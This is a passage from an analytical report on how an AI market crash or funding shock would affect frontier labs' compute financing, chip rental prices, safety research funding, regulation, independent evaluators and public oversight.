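In the largest deal, investors led by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps design the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and must then cover most of any remaining loss on that $30 billion. The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, where Google promises to cover some of the loss if the company renting them fails to pay.

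Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of labs' compute. The interest rates support this. Investors charged 5.75% on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom backs, and 8.5% on the part it doesn't. On $24 billion of debt, the difference is $660 million a year, which is small compared with Anthropic's compute bills. A lab could therefore pay somewhat higher interest rates, but it could not cope if investors refused to lend at all.

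But those lenders made their decisions during a boom, and Anthropic's revenue then grew about fivefold in five months. In May 2026, The Information reported the opposite view from a panel of executives at the specialist cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, who said capital had become the main bottleneck. Both views could be right, because projects with a guarantor as rich as Google can borrow easily, while companies that depend on AI data centres for nearly all their income find it harder.

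In October 2026 shares in specialist cloud companies fell, and Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to such companies. Musk has a financial interest here because his own company rents out compute. But Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's filing a week later contained a new warning that some suppliers depend on outside finance and might deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all. A $34.9 billion part of Anthropic's agreement with Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its site.

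CoreWeave has $72 billion of liabilities and $5 billion of equity, according to Duprey, so a fall of about 7% in the value of its assets would wipe out that equity. If such a company failed, even a lab with plenty of cash could lose access to chips. Its research would slow, but its money could last longer because it would stop paying for those chips.

### What a lab could renegotiate or resell

Anthropic has little equipment of its own to sell. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It could try to sublet unused capacity where its contracts allow.

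A supplier's willingness to accept less depends on what else it could do with the chips. Suppose a lab owes $10 for a block of compute that the supplier could rent to someone else for $6. If the lab can't pay, the supplier is better off accepting $7. If the lab has $200 billion in the bank, the supplier will insist on $10. Anthropic would therefore have to cut research long before its suppliers had much reason to accept less.

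Suppliers that also own Anthropic shares have another reason to avoid a default, but they would probably want more control in return for accepting lower payments. Amazon already has some protection because it can recover $6.2 billion of old loans at maturity by withholding money it owes Anthropic.

### Other labs would feel it differently

OpenAI would run short sooner than Anthropic, because its reserve would cover a little over two years of its forecast cash burn after 2026. If sales stayed at $50 billion a year and OpenAI paid for its entire $856 billion plan, the reserve would last about ten months. But partners will finance part of the plan, and OpenAI could abandon any part that isn't binding, though it hasn't disclosed how much that is.

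OpenAI's sales are also hard to predict. A new model helped raise its annualised revenue by 35% within a single quarter, to more than $40 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report that Willison (2026) quotes. By the end of November, growth had stalled.

Alphabet would probably keep paying for DeepMind, since in mid-2026 it was one of only two American companies outside banking with more cash than Anthropic. But a crash would hurt Alphabet, which is a supplier, shareholder and guarantor of Anthropic. DeepMind might gain chips that Google's cloud customers no longer wanted, while Alphabet had less money for new ones. Pressure on Meta's lab would come mainly from Meta's shareholders, as it did in 2022.

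xAI depends on a rival more than any other lab does. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided $5.0 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. That is 34.5% of the whole company's sales and about two-thirds of the AI segment's. If Anthropic saved money by leaving, xAI would lose most of its income just as other tenants became scarce.

Losing the ability to raise money by selling shares would quickly hurt MiniMax and Z.ai, while Alibaba could keep paying for its Qwen team. Chinese developers could win customers in a slump because their models are cheap, but those customers might not bring in enough revenue to pay for new models.

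### What would happen to chip prices?

A funding loss at one lab probably wouldn't cause a glut of computing power. Many AI chips are in use outside the leading labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so cloud companies could find other customers. If most labs cut back together, the price of computing power could fall a long way because data-centre owners would have already paid most of their costs.

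A rough estimate from Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt site suggests that rents could fall by more than 80% before owners had reason to switch the chips off. The upfront cost, spread over six years, is about $6.3 billion a year, and running costs add $0.9 billion, so the owner needs $7.2 billion a year to recover everything. But the site is worth keeping open at any rent above its running costs.

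A smaller fall in chip rental prices has already happened, caused by supply catching up with demand rather than by a lab failing. Renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023 and between $2 and $3 by late 2024.

Cheaper chips would help academic researchers most with medium-sized experiments. Renting 64 chips for 30 days costs about $138,000 at $3 an hour and about $35,000 at 75 cents, which a research grant could realistically cover. The high estimate for the cost of training GPT-4.5 would fall from about $1.2 billion to $300 million, still far beyond any university's budget. Academics could train small models and study downloadable ones, but they would not gain access to the labs' best systems. Some academics would also lose donations and endowment income in the same crash.

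Smaller developers with paying customers would benefit from lower costs, but those relying on venture capital might fail before they could. American export rules would keep many of the best chips from Chinese buyers, though some could rent capacity abroad. The low prices would eventually end, since AI chips age within several years and few companies would order new data centres during a glut.

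## Would a funding shock help or harm safety and public oversight?

Some campaigners would welcome a funding shock. Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the research programme AI Safety Camp, has argued since October 2024 that a crash would be the best chance of restricting AI. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), Ellen expects labs' executives to be too short of money and too distracted to resist coordinated campaigns, while journalists turn against them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf blames the race for market share and investors' cash for much of the danger, though he doesn't call for a crash. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), agrees that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. If so, a funding shock should reduce the pressure to race.

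Other people who worry about AI risk expect a crash to make things worse. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht thinks it would leave the labs largely intact but ruin the credibility of people who argue for safety rules. Todd says in *AI stocks could crash* that many donors to safety research have their wealth in AI shares.

### How much time would a slump buy?

A funding shock would slow capabilities research, but probably not immediately. Leicht argues that companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing capacity. Todd says a cut in spending might take a couple of years to affect AI progress, since labs would still be receiving data centres that earlier investment had paid for.

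Suppose a lab's compute normally grows fourfold a year but only doubles in each of two slump years. It ends the slump with 4 times its original compute instead of 16 times, which puts it one year behind. Safety researchers would gain that year but would have smaller budgets during the slump. If their budget would otherwise have stayed level, they get more work done before dangerous capabilities arrive only when

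delay in years > share of safety research cut × length of the slump in years

If a funding shock delays capabilities by one year and the slump lasts two years, a 50% cut to safety research is the break-even point. The cash squeeze in the 100-unit model cut long-term safety research by about 40%, which would lose 0.8 of a year's work and gain a full year. That small benefit would disappear if customers wanted fewer chips and the lab used the spare ones for capabilities research. It would also disappear if only one lab ran short of money, because its rivals would carry on at full speed and its safety researchers would still lose their funding.

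Even so, a long slump across the industry could provide more time than the deliberate slowdowns that labs proposed in late 2026. Amodei suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. It found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But nobody can choose when a slump starts, and it might come years before the extra time would be most useful.

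### Would governments use the time?

Amodei called for oversight on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed him. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that eleven weeks later Washington had passed no new laws and there was no real enforcement. Lack of time doesn't explain this, so any extra time from a funding shock might not help much.

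A crash could also make legislators less willing to act. Safety advocates have tried to convince them that AI will matter more than they expect, and Leicht thinks many legislators would take falling share prices as proof that the advocates were wrong. Todd expects the public to think that people who sounded the alarm fell for another bubble. Ellen expected rules aimed at very advanced AI to become harder to pass, and hoped for product liability, worker protection and limits on data scraping instead.

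Crashes often lead to new laws. Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, the Sarbanes-Oxley accounting rules in 2002 and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms in 2010. But these laws mostly protected investors and the financial system. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) traces the prospectus to the railway manias, after which it developed to tell investors what could go wrong for them. After the dot-com crash, Congress tightened accounting rules but didn't require internet companies to make their products more secure. An AI crash would therefore be more likely to produce rules on circular financing and hidden debt than on testing models.

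Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, also starts with financial rules, then proposes a new agency for AI and digital markets. He wants Congress to debate such plans before a crash, because legislators in a hurry tend to shelve reforms that take time to design. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* describes another of his proposals, a law to separate AI software companies from the companies that own data centres. Under it, a parent company such as Alphabet could supply chips to its own lab only by contract.

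Governments have also relaxed safety rules to help an industry in trouble. American carmakers were losing billions of dollars when Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, and that April his administration announced a package of relief from 34 safety and environmental rules. It later scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the regulators hadn't justified this decision, but the carmakers had gained a delay. AI labs could ask for similar relief in a slump, and legislators worried about jobs and pension funds might grant it.

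### Lobbyists and staff

Lobbying costs too little for a funding shock to stop it. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic $720,000. Even if those budgets had since grown tenfold, cutting them would save almost nothing at companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter. A contributor to *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, an online discussion from August 2024, hoped to use a lull in lobbying to lock in regulation, but a lab short of cash would have more reason than a well-funded one to fight a rule that would cost it $1 billion.

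Election spending might fall further, because much of it comes from wealthy individuals and investment firms. Backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged more than $100 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation, so a slump would reduce funding on both sides.

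The claim that talent would spread out has better support. Nagler, Piopiunik and West (2020) found that Florida teachers who started work during a recession were better at raising pupils' maths scores, probably because able graduates had fewer well-paid alternatives. Government AI institutes could benefit in the same way. The UK's institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and DeepMind even when AI funding was plentiful. But in a slump it would need the budget to hire them and would have to compete with Google and Microsoft, which could still pay well.

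Amodei's theory of how a safety-minded lab improves its industry also depends on competition for staff. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few such messages. In a slump, most candidates would have fewer offers to turn down, and a rival that was laying off staff would be less interested in why someone had refused a job.

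### Who would control the strongest models?

If independent labs failed, a few rich companies would hold most of the remaining models, staff and chips. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, competitors take more care when there are fewer of them. A slowdown might also be easier for a few companies to agree on or for a government to impose.

Public oversight could still suffer if a company like Alphabet bought a failing lab, because outsiders would probably learn less about the lab afterwards. Because Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had to disclose far more about its finances and risks than Alphabet discloses about DeepMind.

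A lab's new owner might not be American. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) warns that Chinese systems could become the standard across much of the world, with risks of espionage and hidden backdoors. This is plausible because many Chinese models are cheap, but a worldwide slump would also hurt Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai. Companies with a rich parent or state support are most likely to gain.

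If a frontier lab went bankrupt, administrators would have to raise as much money as they could for creditors, and the lab's most valuable asset might be its model weights. American officials can review a sale to a foreign buyer, but they would have to act quickly. Nobody has had to decide whether a dangerous model can be part of a bankruptcy sale, or who would pay to keep it secure in the meantime.

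### Would governments rescue a lab?

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that a government "backstop" could help finance AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, Donald Trump's main AI adviser at the time, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because other companies would replace any lab that failed. That argument holds if one lab fails, but not if a slump hits all of them. Ramzanali reports that AI investment accounted for more than 90% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, and that pension and insurance funds are exposed to the debt behind data centres. The government might reverse its position if many investors were about to lose their savings.

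The conditions attached to past American rescues varied a good deal.

| Rescue | What the government provided | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysler, 1980 | Guarantees for up to $1.5 billion of loans | Concessions from workers, banks and suppliers, and rights to buy shares |
| Nine large banks, 2008 | $125 billion | Dividends, rights to buy shares and some pay limits, but no duty to lend more |
| General Motors, 2009 | About $50 billion | A new chief executive, a bankruptcy restructuring and majority public ownership |
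| Intel, 2025 | About $9 billion, mostly from grants it had already promised | A stake of about 10%, but no board seat and an agreement to vote with the board on most matters |

Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies and says any help should bring a public benefit, such as a government shareholding. The Intel case shows that a shareholding wouldn't necessarily give the public any control, since a government could own a tenth of a lab and still have no right to see its safety tests.

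The carmakers also offer some evidence that a rescue need not weaken rules. In May 2009, while General Motors and Chrysler depended on federal money, the industry accepted much stricter fuel economy standards for 2012 to 2016. The rescue can't explain everything, because Ford and Toyota accepted the standards without being rescued, partly to avoid a separate set of rules in California. Barack Obama's administration also already wanted these standards, whereas Reagan's wanted fewer rules. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that public fears about AI were becoming a panic. An administration that shares his view would probably not ask for much safety work in return for a rescue.

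### What happened when FTX collapsed

Independent safety researchers at universities and non-profits have already been through a funding shock. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by September the total was more than $160 million. Only part of this went to AI. *The New York Times* later counted about $530 million that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put into AI companies and research, including non-profits and individual researchers. Anthropic received $500 million of that as an investment, leaving about $30 million for everyone else.

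FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Some organisations also had to give money back. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became the evaluator METR, returned $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that had received much more, agreed to repay about $26.8 million.

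The largest remaining funder, Open Philanthropy, paused most new grants in this area that month and resumed them in January 2023 with a higher standard. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Meta's shares had just collapsed. The two main sources of money shrank at the same time for related reasons, as investors were abandoning all kinds of risky technology assets.

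Anthropic, by contrast, kept its $500 million because FTX had bought shares. It raised another $450 million in May 2023 from investors including Google. FTX's collapse therefore hurt the non-profits but left Anthropic free to look for new backers, who were increasingly its suppliers.

Safety research as a whole recovered from FTX's collapse. One estimate put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300 in September 2022, and a later count found 604 in 2025. But ChatGPT's release, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, brought in new donors and persuaded governments to fund safety institutes. The UK committed £100 million in 2023. An AI crash would probably discourage the same donors and governments, so the recovery after FTX is a poor guide to what would happen after a crash.

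Todd expected an AI crash to squeeze safety funding less than in 2023. He made that forecast before Anthropic's value rose above $1 trillion. Its co-founders have since pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees also plan to donate shares. Anthropic shares worth $1 billion in early December 2026 had been worth less than $700 million ten days earlier. Such swings are tolerable when the price is rising over the longer term, but a charity that had hired staff because of a pledge would be in trouble if the price fell for two years.

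Donors could sell some shares now and set aside several years of grants in cash. A reader commenting on Todd's article urged donors to sell all their AI shares, because owning them gives people a reason to oppose strict limits on the industry. Todd was uneasy about this conflict, but replied that selling would mean giving up most of the money if AI transformed the economy, which is when safety work would matter most. His argument is reasonable for an investment portfolio but weaker for an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, because the public has to believe that the evaluator can afford to criticise the company.

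### What evaluators can tell the public

A stock market listing forces a lab to disclose what matters to investors, but this can leave out what matters to everyone else. Chakravorti counts 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing, about 30% of the document, but says they cover harms only as possible costs to the company. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm the company's products could do to other people. Anthropic also warns investors that people may use its public statements about AI risk against it in court, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer shorter statements.

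Outside evaluators can see more than shareholders but can't always publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic gave METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster.

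That is a good reason if racing is dangerous, but it also protects a commercial secret. Readers can't tell which motive mattered more or check the estimate themselves. Still, the arrangement worked better than the company's own reporting, since METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of a breach of trust over sensitive information, while they accused it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on employees to explain the data will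 learn less if those employees fear for their jobs.

OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors at about that time, but this doesn't show that money influenced the dismissals. Labs have commercial reasons for secrecy in a boom, when a lab with a lead wants to hide how it got ahead, and also in a slump, when a lab looking for a rescuer wants to hide anything that might deter one. Staff also have more to lose by speaking up in a slump, because they have fewer job offers elsewhere. A bankruptcy could open internal records to courts and creditors, though probably too late to prevent any harm.

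### Which remedies would survive a slump?

A useful protection has to work when a lab is short of chips as well as when it is short of cash.

| Remedy | In a boom | In a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties to assess and test models | Labs can easily afford them but may rush | They protect required tests, but labs ask for relief |
| Published safety spending | Growing totals can hide a falling share | Cuts are visible if the definition stays the same |
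| Money set aside for a 90-day delay | Cheap to build up | Valuable, if managers can't spend it on anything else |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Slows research when it is fastest | Matters less, because labs train fewer models |
| Liability for harm | Strong, because labs have money to lose | Weak for a lab near bankruptcy |

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose duties that don't vary with a lab's budget. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models, secure them and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Neither law sets a minimum for safety staff or compute, and both leave labs considerable freedom in how they meet these duties. Under SB 53, for example,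 a lab could publish a weaker framework during a funding slump as long as it explained the change.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The EU's maximum fine would shrink if a lab's sales fell in a slump, but it would still be large. Requiring approval before sale, as drug regulation does, would be a stronger protection than either fine, but neither law requires it.

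Publishing safety spending would help most if regulators set the definitions. Labs should report long-term safety research separately from product-facing safety work, because a single total can hide a cut. For each, they should give the amount of money and compute and its share of the lab's total. Labs would be tempted to relabel ordinary engineering as safety, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample of projects.

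Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving each launch, including continuing bills and the effect on pay. Anthropic could easily afford such a delay now. If it cost half of 90 days' revenue from recent models, or about $6.7 billion, that would be under 3% of the company's estimated reserve after the listing. The same loss would be a third of a reserve that had shrunk to $20 billion, so the money has to be kept where managers can't reach it when cash runs short, such as in an account that only an independent safety committee can release. Bank regulators similarly require banks to build up extra capital in good years.

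Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside labs and the waiting period. VandeHei and Allen report that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply.

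Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate, and over six generations of models it would total only 84 days. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although other news came out that day too. The company calls the wait an experiment and could drop it in a slump, which is the best argument for putting it in law. Because the wait restricts research rather than sales, it would cost a lab less than a delayed release when cash is short.

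Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies that helped write them. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs and small developers can't. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue but 20% for a company with $500 million in sales. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models above a very high compute threshold. Amodei's plan could do the same. But a threshold would leave out smaller models that people can download and modify, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too.

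Sacks's objection would be stronger in a slump. Fixed costs take a larger share of falling revenue, so they would burden OpenAI more than Alphabet and could concentrate the industry faster. The government could pay for evaluators itself, which would also make them less dependent on the labs, but it would then have to protect their budget from government cuts.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The EU's new liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, let people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that the developer was careless. Liability works well when a lab is worth $1 trillion. A lab that couldn't pay its suppliers couldn't compensate victims either, so the threat of lawsuits would least deter the labs most tempted to cut corners.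 Compulsory insurance would help if labs had to buy it years in advance, but no insurer could cover a true catastrophe.

Some remedies are possible only in a slump. Ramzanali wants Congress to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and to fund useful AI research that companies stop paying for. Long-term safety research would be an obvious candidate for that funding. If a government had already decided who could use the chips and which research it would fund, it could hire a lab's dismissed safety team within weeks, before the researchers took other jobs.
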